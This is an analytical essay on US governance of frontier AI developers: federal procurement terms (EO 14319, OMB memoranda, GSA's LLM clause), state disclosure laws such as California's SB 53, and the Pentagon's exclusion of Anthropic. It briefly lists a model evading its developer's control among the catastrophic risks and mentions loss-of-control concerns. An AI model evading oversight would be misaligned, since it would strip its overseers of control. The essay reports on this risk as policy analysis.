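# Federal Procurement and State Transparency Laws as Ways to Govern Frontier AI Developers

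## Why Washington acts as a buyer and the states as lawmakers

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In the United States, the federal and state governments use very different tools to govern these developers. Federal agencies buy AI systems and write conditions into the contracts. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risk, whether or not they sell to a government. Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI, and states were still moving ahead without one in early December 2026, as Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

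### A customer and a lawmaker

Procurement is government purchasing, including the rules and contract terms that go with it. A city buying office paper, for example, can require recycled stock without passing a new law, because any customer is free to buy elsewhere. A mill that does not want to meet this condition can decline to bid and keep selling ordinary paper to other customers.

By contrast, a law that requires seat belts in new cars covers every carmaker that sells in the territory, including those that would rather leave the belts out. A carmaker cannot avoid the law by refusing to sell to the government.

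A buyer's leverage over a company depends on how much the company wants the sale. The federal government is such a large customer that its leverage can be considerable, and National Law Review observed in May 2026 that obligations in federal contracts often become expectations in the wider market. A government that legislates can bind every company at once, but it first needs enough votes to pass the law and may then have to defend it in court.

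### What an order, a memorandum, a clause and a statute can bind

An executive order is a written directive from the President. It mainly governs the officials and agencies under the President and usually affects private individuals only indirectly, according to an older Congressional Research Service guide, *Executive Orders*. An order can have the force of law only where the President draws on a power that the Constitution or an act of Congress grants. To decide whether the President has that power, courts still use a test that Justice Robert Jackson set out in 1952, when the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills. A later President can also generally revoke any order he or she disagrees with, according to the research service's later guide of the same title (Richards, 2021). In practice, a President can tell agencies what to look for in the software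 they buy without much legal trouble. Telling a private company to hand over its test results is harder and usually takes a statute.

An agency memorandum ranks below an executive order. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees how agencies spend and manage, uses memoranda to tell agencies how to carry out the President's policy on AI. Agencies must follow them, but a developer is bound only when a contracting officer writes their requirements into a contract. Memoranda also tend to lapse when the order behind them is revoked. *Artificial Authority* (Estrada, 2025), a law review article on federal and state power over AI, describes how the Trump administration told the budget office to revise or repeal the AI memoranda it had issued in 2024 under President Biden's order.

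A contract clause binds the parties who sign. It can also reach suppliers through a flow-down, a term that the main contractor must pass on to them. For example, a software firm that sells an agency a chatbot may have to impose the agency's terms on the company that built the underlying model, even if that company never dealt with the agency.

A statute binds everyone it names. Agencies and courts can enforce it against a company that never agreed to it and never wanted government business. A President or governor who dislikes it cannot withdraw it, because repeal takes another vote of the legislature. A state statute can also be preempted, meaning displaced by federal law. Congress can preempt state law expressly, or a court can find that a state rule conflicts with a federal one. Congress can also choose floor preemption, which displaces weaker state laws and leaves more protective ones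 in force.

Much of the current dispute is about which federal actions count as law that can preempt state AI laws. Estrada finds no federal statute that preempts state regulation of AI, and considers it constitutionally doubtful that a President can override or penalise state laws by presidential action. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the main attempts over the past year were an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute. The order, EO 14365 of December 2025, set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Giving such instructions to federal lawyers is well within a President's power, but judges decide whether a state law is struck down.

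### Which companies and which dangers

The statutes use numerical thresholds to separate frontier developers from everyone else. California's SB 53 covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. A machine performing a trillion operations per second would take about three million years to reach 10^26. The heavier duties apply only to a developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

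The same text defines the danger at issue. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident has to come about in one of a few ways:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
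- with no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

This narrow list does not cover job losses, biased decisions or most misinformation. California also explicitly excludes the federal government's lawful activity, so if an agency buys a model and uses it lawfully, the resulting risk is not a catastrophic risk under the state's law, however dangerous the use.

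In June 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) placed AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control among the risks for which evidence was unclear but growing. Some specialists thought such harms were decades away, while others thought societal-scale harm could come within months. The hacking risk, at least, has developed quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems on its own. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, credits this episode with reviving the White House's interest in safety. By November, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, was citing recent break-ins by AI agents as a reason to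 expect the incoming Congress to focus on cybersecurity.

### The federal order of 2023 and its revocation

Washington did briefly try to command developers directly. President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Most of it gave work to the government itself, more than 100 agency actions by Estrada's count. One section went further. It told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, powerful models with possible military or other dangerous uses. As the text in the Federal Register (2023) shows, those companies had to tell the government about:

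- their training plans and the security around them;
- who held the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model.

Until the Secretary set other technical conditions, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

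Biden could impose this requirement on private companies because the section relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives Presidents certain powers over industry for national defence. Companies had to report to the government but not to the public, and the section did not let officials stop a model's release.

It was also easy to undo. Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it among the 78 orders and memoranda he cancelled that day. Some accounts, including Estrada's, wrongly attribute the revocation to EO 14179, which Trump signed three days later. That order, published in the Federal Register (2025), told officials to review everything agencies had done under the Biden order and to draw up a plan for American leadership in AI. Federal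 reporting duties for frontier developers had lasted less than fifteen months, and Congress had not voted on creating or ending them.

The plan, published in July 2025, treated regulation mostly as an obstacle and recommended that agencies restrict some funding for states with burdensome AI rules. The administration kept the tools that a President can use without new legislation, the largest of which is federal purchasing. An administration that rejects regulation of the industry can still set demanding terms as a customer, because it can send them to agencies by order and memorandum and have contracting officers put them into contracts.

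Washington has some other means. CSIS notes that in June 2026 the government used export controls to block people who are not US citizens from accessing two Anthropic models. That spring, officials had also considered reviewing the most capable models before release, but the order issued in June let companies choose whether to give the government early access.

### California's veto and the turn to transparency

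California had started before the federal order fell. In February 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the first bill at either level of government to focus specifically on extreme risks from frontier models, according to Phillips-Robins and Singer (2025), in *The State of State AI Law*. It was a much heavier instrument than anything a state has since enacted for frontier models. It would have:

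- made developers liable when their models caused or materially enabled critical harms;
- required them to build in a way to shut a model down completely;
- made cloud computing companies monitor customers who were training AI;
- set up a state board to oversee frontier models.

Developers would also have had to submit their safety plans to the state attorney general, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Critics worried about how the shutdown rule would affect openly released models, which anyone can copy and run, and about cloud companies prying into their customers' business.

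Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill selected its targets. He wrote that a rule for only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also faulted the bill for ignoring where and how people use a system. But he did not accept that the matter belonged to Washington, and wrote that "a California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress failed to act, provided that it rested on evidence. California had some standing to say this, since by the governor's count it was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

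That same month Newsom had asked three academics and policy experts, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, for a report on how to proceed. The resulting California Report of June 2025 took no position on any bill. Its guiding idea was "trust but verify". Developers know more about their own models than officials do, so policy should use that knowledge, but it should also require developers to publish what they know and let outsiders check it. Bommasani and colleagues drew this lesson partly from the tobacco industry, where suppression of independent research had kept consumers uninformed, and partly from the energy industry, whose internal documents showed early knowledge of climate risk. They added that they were not accusing AI companies of the same motives.

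In the report, Bommasani and colleagues also answered the complaint that nobody knows enough yet to regulate. They argued that the first rules can be ones that produce evidence, and recommended public disclosure, protection for whistleblowers and outside testers, and a system for reporting harmful incidents. They could point out that, in the months since the veto, OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and Anthropic had added safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that they were needed. I find these warnings the most persuasive part of the case for disclosure laws because they came from the developers' own publications.

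These warnings came from the developers' own publications. No general law required the developers to keep issuing them, which is a fair argument for making disclosure mandatory.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed the report closely and relied on transparency instead of prescribed safety standards. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) calls it "much narrower than its predecessor". Anthropic supported it, while several technology trade groups opposed it or asked for changes. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. But SB 53 kept the 10^26 threshold, so his stated objection to SB 1047 applies to much of it as well. The removal of the liability and shutdown provisions probably explains his signature better than any change in how the law identifies dangerous models.

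The "verify" half of the report's idea was harder to enact. Legislators removed a requirement for independent audits from SB 53 before it passed, and New York dropped a similar duty from its RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, according to CSIS. Illinois, which became the third state to enact such a law on July 6, 2026, did require a yearly audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). At the signing, Governor JB Pritzker complained that Congress and the President should be passing similar legislation but had so far been unwilling (WTTW News, *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks*, 2026).

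Congress has not preempted state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in the summer of 2025 to drop a proposed moratorium on them, and the leading House bill on frontier AI was still under revision at the start of December 2026, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. For now, the same few companies face a federal customer that can refuse to buy and three states that can compel disclosure. What can each of these powers make a developer do, and can one replace the other?

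## How federal purchasing rules become obligations for AI developers

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed EO 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires agencies to buy only large language models (LLMs), AI models that generate text in answer to a prompt, that are truthful and politically neutral. The order could affect a developer's obligations only after a White House memorandum, an agency's standard clause and a signed contract had put its requirements into effect, and often only after a further contract between the vendor and the company that built the model. The clause that the main civilian purchasing agency put into effect in October 2026 requires reasonable efforts at accuracy and objectivity, a much weaker demand than the order's requirement of neutrality.

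### The order and the budget office's memoranda

Trump confined the order to purchasing. He wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace", but that it had an obligation not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. The order has two "unbiased AI principles":

- **Truth-seeking.** A model must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty.
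- **Ideological neutrality.** A model must not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into its outputs, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

Trump gave the Office of Management and Budget 120 days to write guidance. After that, agency heads had to put the principles into every new contract for an LLM. Each contract also had to require the vendor to pay for taking the system out of service if the agency ended the contract over a breach that the vendor had failed to fix within a reasonable time.

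The budget office had already issued two general memoranda on AI on April 3, 2025. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI. Its strictest rules are for "high-impact" systems, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or otherwise significant effect on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment. It must then monitor the system, train the staff who run it, keep a human able to intervene, and give affected people a way to appeal. An agency that cannot meet these requirements must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. These duties fall on officials, but an agency can hardly assess a model without information from its developer, so it has good reason to ask for that information in the contract.

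M-25-22, which covers buying, directs agencies to forbid vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without explicit consent, to avoid terms that would lock them into one supplier, and to favour AI developed and produced in the United States. It has applied to new solicitations since about October 2025. The data terms also have a basis in statute. In the Advancing American AI Act of 2022, Congress told the Office of Management and Budget to make sure that AI contracts protect privacy and settle who owns and secures the data.

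M-26-04, of December 11, 2025, carries out the order on "woke AI". Agencies must get enough information from a vendor to judge whether its model complies with the two principles, as Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025) explains. At a minimum they must ask for:

- an acceptable use policy, in which the developer sets out appropriate and inappropriate uses;
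- model, system or data cards, which summarise how the developer trained and tested the model, and its known limits;
- resources for users, such as tutorials and guides;
- a way for users to report outputs that break the principles.

An agency that wants more detail can also ask about training, system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before the user types anything), content filters, bias test results, the controls available to the customer, and any changes a third party has made to the model. ExecutiveGov reported that agencies should avoid demanding the model's weights.

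The minimum list is not very demanding, because frontier developers already publish usage policies, system cards and user guides for their ordinary customers, and many chatbots have a button for reporting a bad answer. The further list could reveal more, but only if the official knows what to ask for. Under both lists, the vendor gives its answers to the buyer, and the memorandum does not require the vendor to publish them.

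### How a memorandum gets into a contract

The contracting officers who sign for the government mostly use standard contract wording. For much of the civilian government, that wording comes from the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can use. Agencies place orders through its best-known program, the Multiple Award Schedule, which is in effect a catalogue of approved suppliers with long-term contracts.

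GSA changes the schedule's standard terms through a numbered "refresh" and then sends existing suppliers a mass modification of their contracts. According to the National Law Review's *The GSA AI Clause Clock Is About to Start* (2026), suppliers would have 60 days to accept, exceptions are rare, and GSA can decline to extend the contract of a supplier that has not signed. A company can refuse, but it may lose its entire schedule contract, including products that have nothing to do with AI.

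GSA first tried this route for AI. On March 6, 2026, it posted a nine-page draft of clause 552.239-7001 as part of Refresh 31 and gave industry two weeks to respond. Kelsey Hayes, a lawyer who advises government contractors, said she had never seen anything so substantive pushed through a schedule modification, according to FedScoop's *GSA extends comments on sweeping AI clause after industry pushback*. GSA extended the deadline to April 3 and moved the clause to Refresh 32. On June 17, it published a rewritten draft in the Federal Register as *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) and asked for comments by August 3. That version would have extended the clause from schedule contracts to all contracts that GSA administers.

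The table compares the text of the March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), with two law firms' accounts of the June draft, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) and *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026).

| Provision | March 2026 draft | June 2026 draft |
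|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Contracts for AI capabilities | Contracts under which an LLM will process government data, except common commercial products and incidental uses |
| Licence | Irrevocable for the life of the contract, for "any lawful Government purpose" | Only for the purposes and scope of work in the contract or order |
| Refusals by the model | No refusals based on the contractor's or provider's "discretionary policies" | No such term |
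| Foreign AI | American systems only; no foreign components | "Maximize" use of models that US-incorporated entities develop, manage and operate; incidental foreign components allowed if they bring no security risk or foreign control |
| Disclosure | Every AI system in use, within 30 days of award; documentation on request | Similar duties, with up to 120 days to list models if the contract gives no date; no duty to reveal source code, weights or trade secrets |
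| Data | Government owns inputs, outputs and custom work; no training on its data | Same, but the contractor keeps its pre-existing "Background Data" |
| Unbiased AI principles | "Commercial efforts" to comply | Contractor must "ensure" compliance |
| Notice and cure | None; contractor pays uncapped decommissioning costs after termination for cause | Written notice, an explanation and a chance to fix the problem; contracting officer sets a cap on costs |

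The March terms on licence and refusals would have worked together. If a developer banned customers from using its model for bulk surveillance, the licence for any lawful purpose would have let an agency ignore that ban wherever the surveillance was legal. The refusal term would have prohibited the vendor from letting the system refuse the request on grounds of company policy. FedScoop noted that the wording echoed the "all lawful use" policy at the centre of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

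The scope of the ban on refusals is less clear. GSA added that vendors would not have to retrain a model or alter its weights. On a natural reading, a vendor would have had to switch off a filter outside the model that blocks certain requests, but might have been able to keep refusals trained into the model. The same request could then have gone through on one company's product and failed on another's, depending on how each had built its safeguards.

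The June wording removed both terms, so GSA no longer asks for such broad rights by default. The licence now extends to the purposes in the contract, and an agency with enough bargaining power can still negotiate a very broad list of purposes.

The March rule on foreign AI was probably unworkable. It prohibited any AI component that a non-US entity had made, developed or controlled, and Pullin and colleagues point out that this included open-source components. Modern AI systems depend heavily on open-source software with contributors in many countries, so few products could have complied. The disclosure rules were also ambiguous. Contractors had to report whether anyone had modified a system to meet a "non-U.S. federal government" framework, which presumably refers to foreign governments but could also include US states. In that case, a vendor would have had to report changes made to meet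 California's requirements.

GSA tightened the neutrality provision in June. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of federal contractors, objected in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that no current model can guarantee truthful answers and that nobody can objectively test for terms like "neutral" and "ideological dogmas". The first objection is hard to answer, since even the best models still produce false answers that sound confident. The second is a little overstated, because researchers do measure political slant in models, but they do not agree on a single method, and a contracting officer would have had to pick one.

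Trump's order had called for a reasonable period to cure, but GSA's March draft left it out. The June draft gave the contractor written notice and a chance to fix the problem, but did not specify how long the contractor would have. It also left the cap on costs as a blank percentage for the contracting officer to fill in.

### The clause in force since October 2026

GSA issued the clause on September 28, 2026, and it took effect on October 19. Contracting officers now use it, but it is not a final regulation. GSA adopted it as a class deviation, an approved departure from the agency's regular acquisition rules, under a memorandum by its senior procurement executive (Koses (2026), in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*). FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* explains that the clause therefore remains policy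 until GSA rescinds it or turns it into a regulation. GSA has promised a formal rulemaking with another round of public comment but has given no dates.

The clause goes into new GSA solicitations and the resulting contracts, and officers may add it to existing contracts. Suppliers on the schedule will get it through refreshes and mass modifications, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. Pullin and colleagues had expected Refresh 32 to add it.

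GSA narrowed the clause considerably after the summer's comments. It now applies only when the government is buying a system in which an LLM is a "material feature" and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it (Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026)). It normally doesn't cover a consultancy whose staff use a chatbot to draft reports. GSA also removed most mentions of "unbiased AI principles", along with the ban on embedding partisan judgments. Contractors must instead use reasonable efforts to make the model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete.

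Trump's order still directs agency heads to put both principles into their contracts, but GSA's clause now contains little more than the one about truth. An agency that wants to follow the order fully would have to add its own wording. GSA kept the right to run automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content". It can also suspend use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft had tied suspension to performance problems.

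A few of the surviving terms concern safety. The contractor must tell the government within seven days about a material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails or degrades its truthfulness. The system must give officials a commercially reasonable way to oversee it and intervene. If it works through intermediate steps, such as searching for documents or carrying out a task in stages, it must make a summary of the recorded steps available, but it doesn't have to explain the model's internal reasoning.

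The duty to report incidents is less useful for this purpose. A contractor has 72 hours to report a security incident that may affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of government data. The Coalition had complained that the June draft took its definition of an incident from a general cybersecurity statute and included nothing specific to AI, but GSA's rewrite still ties the duty to government data. If a model gave a user dangerous help with a pathogen and no government data was at risk, the contractor would probably not have to report it under this term.

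Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’* that suppliers welcomed many of the changes but still worried about how the clause would work in practice. Most of the difficulty lies one step further down the supply chain, with the company that made the model.

### Reaching the company that made the model

When the government buys AI from an intermediary, a flow-down term is its only contractual route to the developer. *Mandatory FAR Flow Down Clauses and Best Practices* (Rizzo and Dixon, 2024) explains that the clause itself usually specifies what a contractor must pass on. The contractor must copy some clauses into the subcontract word for word, but can put the substance of others in its own words. Under a doctrine from a 1963 case, courts sometimes treat a missing clause as part of a government contract, but only where the clause reflects a deeply ingrained strand of procurement policy. A clause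 that GSA wrote in 2026 would probably be too new to qualify.

GSA changed which companies its terms cover. The March version made the contractor answerable for any "service provider" anywhere in the supply chain. The June version distinguished the company that trains a model from those that host it, adapt it or deliver the finished product, and included a separate flow-down clause for each. Over the summer, Bruce Andrews of the chipmaker Nvidia argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." The version in force takes this approach, requiring the contractor to pass terms on to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy or operate the AI, but only to the extent that they handle government data.

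A developer can therefore supply the model behind a federal system and have no obligations under the flow-down clause. This happens when the developer publishes a model's weights and an integrator runs them on its own servers, because the developer never sees government data. A developer that serves the model from its own data centres receives every prompt, so the terms should apply to it. The clause treats developers mainly as custodians of data, and largely leaves out how they trained a model and what it might do when others use it.

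Consider a firm of 200 people that sells an agency an assistant for answering staff questions about travel rules. The firm wrote the interface and the search system. The model belongs to a frontier developer, and the firm got access to it by clicking to accept the developer's standard terms. Under the June draft, the firm would have had to do at least four things that depended on the developer:

1. Certify within 30 days of award whether anyone had configured the model to comply with non-US rules. A developer that sells in Europe may well have done so, but it does not normally give its customers a list of such changes.
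2. Show due diligence by getting the developer to accept flow-down terms, or to sign an attestation that it had met them. The Coalition wrote that the major providers' terms are not negotiable and that they do not issue attestations contract by contract.
3. Give the agency 30 days' notice before a material change to the model. The firm might learn of the change only from the developer's release notes.
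4. Ensure the neutrality of a model that it had not trained and could not inspect.

The firm could have declined the work, or signed and hoped the certification was accurate, but signing risked liability under the False Claims Act. A company that knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss plus penalties, and "knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. A manager who certifies facts about a model with no means of checking them comes close to reckless disregard.

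The Coalition proposed letting contractors rely on the security certificates that developers already publish, and shielding contractors from liability when a developer refuses to cooperate. It also suggested that GSA negotiate terms with the frontier companies itself and publish a list of those that had agreed. This last idea is a good one, because a 200-person reseller has almost none of the bargaining power that GSA has with a frontier developer.

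The clause in force is less demanding, though it still applies to the firm because the agency is buying the assistant and typing government data into it. According to The Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), the firm must now use "best efforts" to vet its suppliers and can cite their attestations and existing audit or certification materials. After due diligence, it must report changes made for foreign governments, and it must report a material violation within 72 hours of actually knowing about it. GSA also capped decommissioning costs at 25% of the affected order, so the firm would owe at most $100,000 on a $400,000 order.

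According to Mondaq, GSA's clause overrides a contractor's commercial agreements, but only between the government and the contractor. The developer never agreed to the clause, so its click-through terms still bind the contractor. Those terms may let the developer train on whatever customers type in, which is common according to the National Law Review's article. The clause forbids such training unless the contract expressly authorises it, so the contractor could be in breach from the first day of ordinary use. It would have to move to a business agreement that rules out training, buy access through a cloud provider with suitable terms, or change models. When enough resellers do this, developers have a commercial reason to offer a version that meets the government's terms. This is probably how the clause will influence most developers that do not sell to agencies directly.

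### What the government can do about a breach

An agency that finds a problem can ask for a fix or suspend use of the model. If the contractor fails to fix the problem, the agency can terminate the contract for cause. This hurts the company's record when it bids again, and the contractor may have to pay decommissioning costs. In serious cases, the government can temporarily bar a company from federal contracts. Agencies can also end most contracts for convenience, without alleging a breach, if they pay for the work done and certain costs of stopping. A contractor that disagrees can take the dispute to a board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims.

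These remedies belong to the agency, and if it overlooks a breach, members of the public generally cannot enforce the contract in its place. The agency's claim is also against the company that signed the contract. In the example above, the agency could recover money from the 200-person firm, while the frontier developer would lose one small customer.

### The link to economy and efficiency

A President who wants to put conditions on federal contracts usually relies on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949. Congress passed the Act to give the government an economical and efficient system for buying and managing property, and it lets the President prescribe policies he or she considers necessary to carry it out. Nearly every dispute about presidential purchasing conditions is over how much authority that wording gives the President.

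The leading case is *AFL-CIO v. Kahn*, which the federal appeals court in Washington decided in 1979. President Carter wanted to slow inflation but had no power to impose wage and price controls, so he asked all companies to follow voluntary standards and required large federal contractors to certify that they did. Trade unions sued, but the court upheld the requirement because it found a "sufficiently close nexus", or connection, between it and the Act's aims of economy and efficiency. If contractors held down wages and prices, the government's bills should rise more slowly. The judges accepted that some contracts might cost more in the short run, when the lowest bidder did not comply. They also warned that their decision did not give the President unlimited power under the Act.

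The test is loose, and judges have applied it in very different ways. In 2021 President Biden required contractors to have their workers vaccinated against COVID-19, on the theory that healthier workers miss fewer days and deliver better value. The same year he raised the minimum wage on federal contracts to $15 an hour, arguing that better pay reduces turnover and improves work. Federal appeals courts, which each cover a group of states, split on both:

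| Appeals court | Vaccine order | Wage order |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit | Against (2022) | For (2025) |
| Sixth Circuit | Against (2023) | |
| Ninth Circuit | For (2023), later vacated as moot | Against (2024) |
| Tenth Circuit | | For (2024) |
| Eleventh Circuit | Against (2022) | |

The Fifth Circuit ruled against the President on the vaccine order and for him on the wage order, while the Ninth Circuit did the reverse. In the vaccine case, the Fifth Circuit worried that the government's theory had no limit and would also let a President order contractors' employees to lose weight. In the wage case, the Ninth Circuit held that the Act's statement of purpose about economy and efficiency gives the President no power by itself, and that an order needs support in the Act's operative provisions. Biden revoked the vaccine order in 2023 and Trump revoked the wage order in 2025, before the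 Supreme Court had ruled on how far the Act reaches.

Whether a condition on AI purchases is legally defensible depends on how closely it relates to what the government is buying. Terms on data security, accuracy and moving to another supplier are the easiest to defend, because an agency that buys an unreliable or insecure product wastes money. Neutrality is more contestable, but an agency can plausibly argue that bias makes a research assistant less useful. A requirement that a developer test every model it builds for help with biological weapons, including models it never sells to the government, would be much harder to defend. The public might benefit a great deal, but the government would save money as a customer only indirectly, and the judges who rejected the vaccine order would probably see the requirement as regulation of the company's general conduct. Congress could remove most of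 the doubt by authorising such a condition in a statute.

### Conditions that reach speech outside the contract

Even when Congress clearly authorizes it, the government may not use its money to control what people say on their own behalf. The Supreme Court applied this rule in 2013, in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society*. Congress had offered funds to groups fighting HIV/AIDS abroad only if they adopted a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some groups worked with sex workers and feared losing their trust if they adopted such a policy. Nobody challenged a separate rule against using the federal money to promote prostitution.

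The justices struck down the required policy by six votes to two. Chief Justice Roberts distinguished conditions that define what a federal programme pays for from those that "leverage funding to regulate speech outside the contours of the program itself". The government can choose which message to fund, but it cannot make an organisation profess a belief as a condition of taking part, because the organisation then has to hold to that belief in everything else it does.

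The case was about grants, and a buyer has more room than a funder to specify a product. A clause that bars the assistant on an agency's computers from volunteering political opinions specifies the product the agency is buying. The clause would look much more like the condition the Court struck down if it required the developer to remove such opinions from every product it sells, or to publicly disavow diversity programmes. The law is also unsettled on how far a model's outputs count as the developer's own speech, and a developer's argument would be weaker if they do not.

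The difficult cases fall in between, because a developer may serve all its customers from the same weights. If a different system prompt or filter satisfies the government, the developer can still offer the public whatever it likes. But if it has to retrain the model to comply, it may decide that a separate federal model is too expensive and change the product for everyone. The Coalition raised this as a practical problem, warning that part of the June draft, read literally, would force contractors to maintain a government-specific version of each commercial model. Softening the requirement to reasonable efforts makes a constitutional challenge less likely, because a vendor can now argue for a modest adjustment to the product it delivers.

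A related rule protects companies that already work for the government. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a Kansas rubbish hauler had lost his contract after publicly criticising the county commissioners. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from losing their work in retaliation for speaking on matters of public concern, although courts must weigh this protection against the government's legitimate interests as a customer. The Court did not decide whether a company bidding for its first government contract has the same protection.

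## What happened when the Pentagon excluded Anthropic

The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, excluded Anthropic from its supply chain after the company refused to let the military use its Claude models for every lawful purpose. Anthropic sued in 2026, claiming that the government had retaliated against it for its speech. In August a federal judge in California ruled that officials had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising them. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel exclusion under a different statute, ruling that the Pentagon had acted because of a disagreement over contract terms.

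### From a $200 million agreement to a ban

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic to support Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting. From March 2025 it used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through other companies' platforms. In July 2025 its AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

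Anthropic allowed the military more uses of Claude than it allowed ordinary customers. The Pentagon could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could choose a target and fire by itself. Anthropic could not see how the military used the Claude Gov models and had no technical means of enforcing these two limits on them.

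In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon insisted on a contract term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. From December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

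On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to every Pentagon contract for AI services, directing in a memorandum that each include an "any lawful use" term. That month, an Anthropic executive asked a military software vendor about Claude's use in an overseas operation, which press reports identified as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Michael took the question as a challenge to the operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use, but the government later made the episode part of its case.

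Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and said that other vendors had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the term. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats Claude as a danger to military systems and the other as indispensable to the military. On February 26 Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

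Before the deadline, at 3:47 p.m. on February 27, President Trump posted an order on social media telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that no military contractor, supplier or partner could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have stopped a company that sells boots to the army from buying Claude for its accounts department.

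Civilian agencies complied quickly. The General Services Administration and the Treasury cut off access, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to use Claude. On March 4 Anthropic received formal notice that Hegseth had designated it a supply-chain risk under two statutes. That morning, Michael sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

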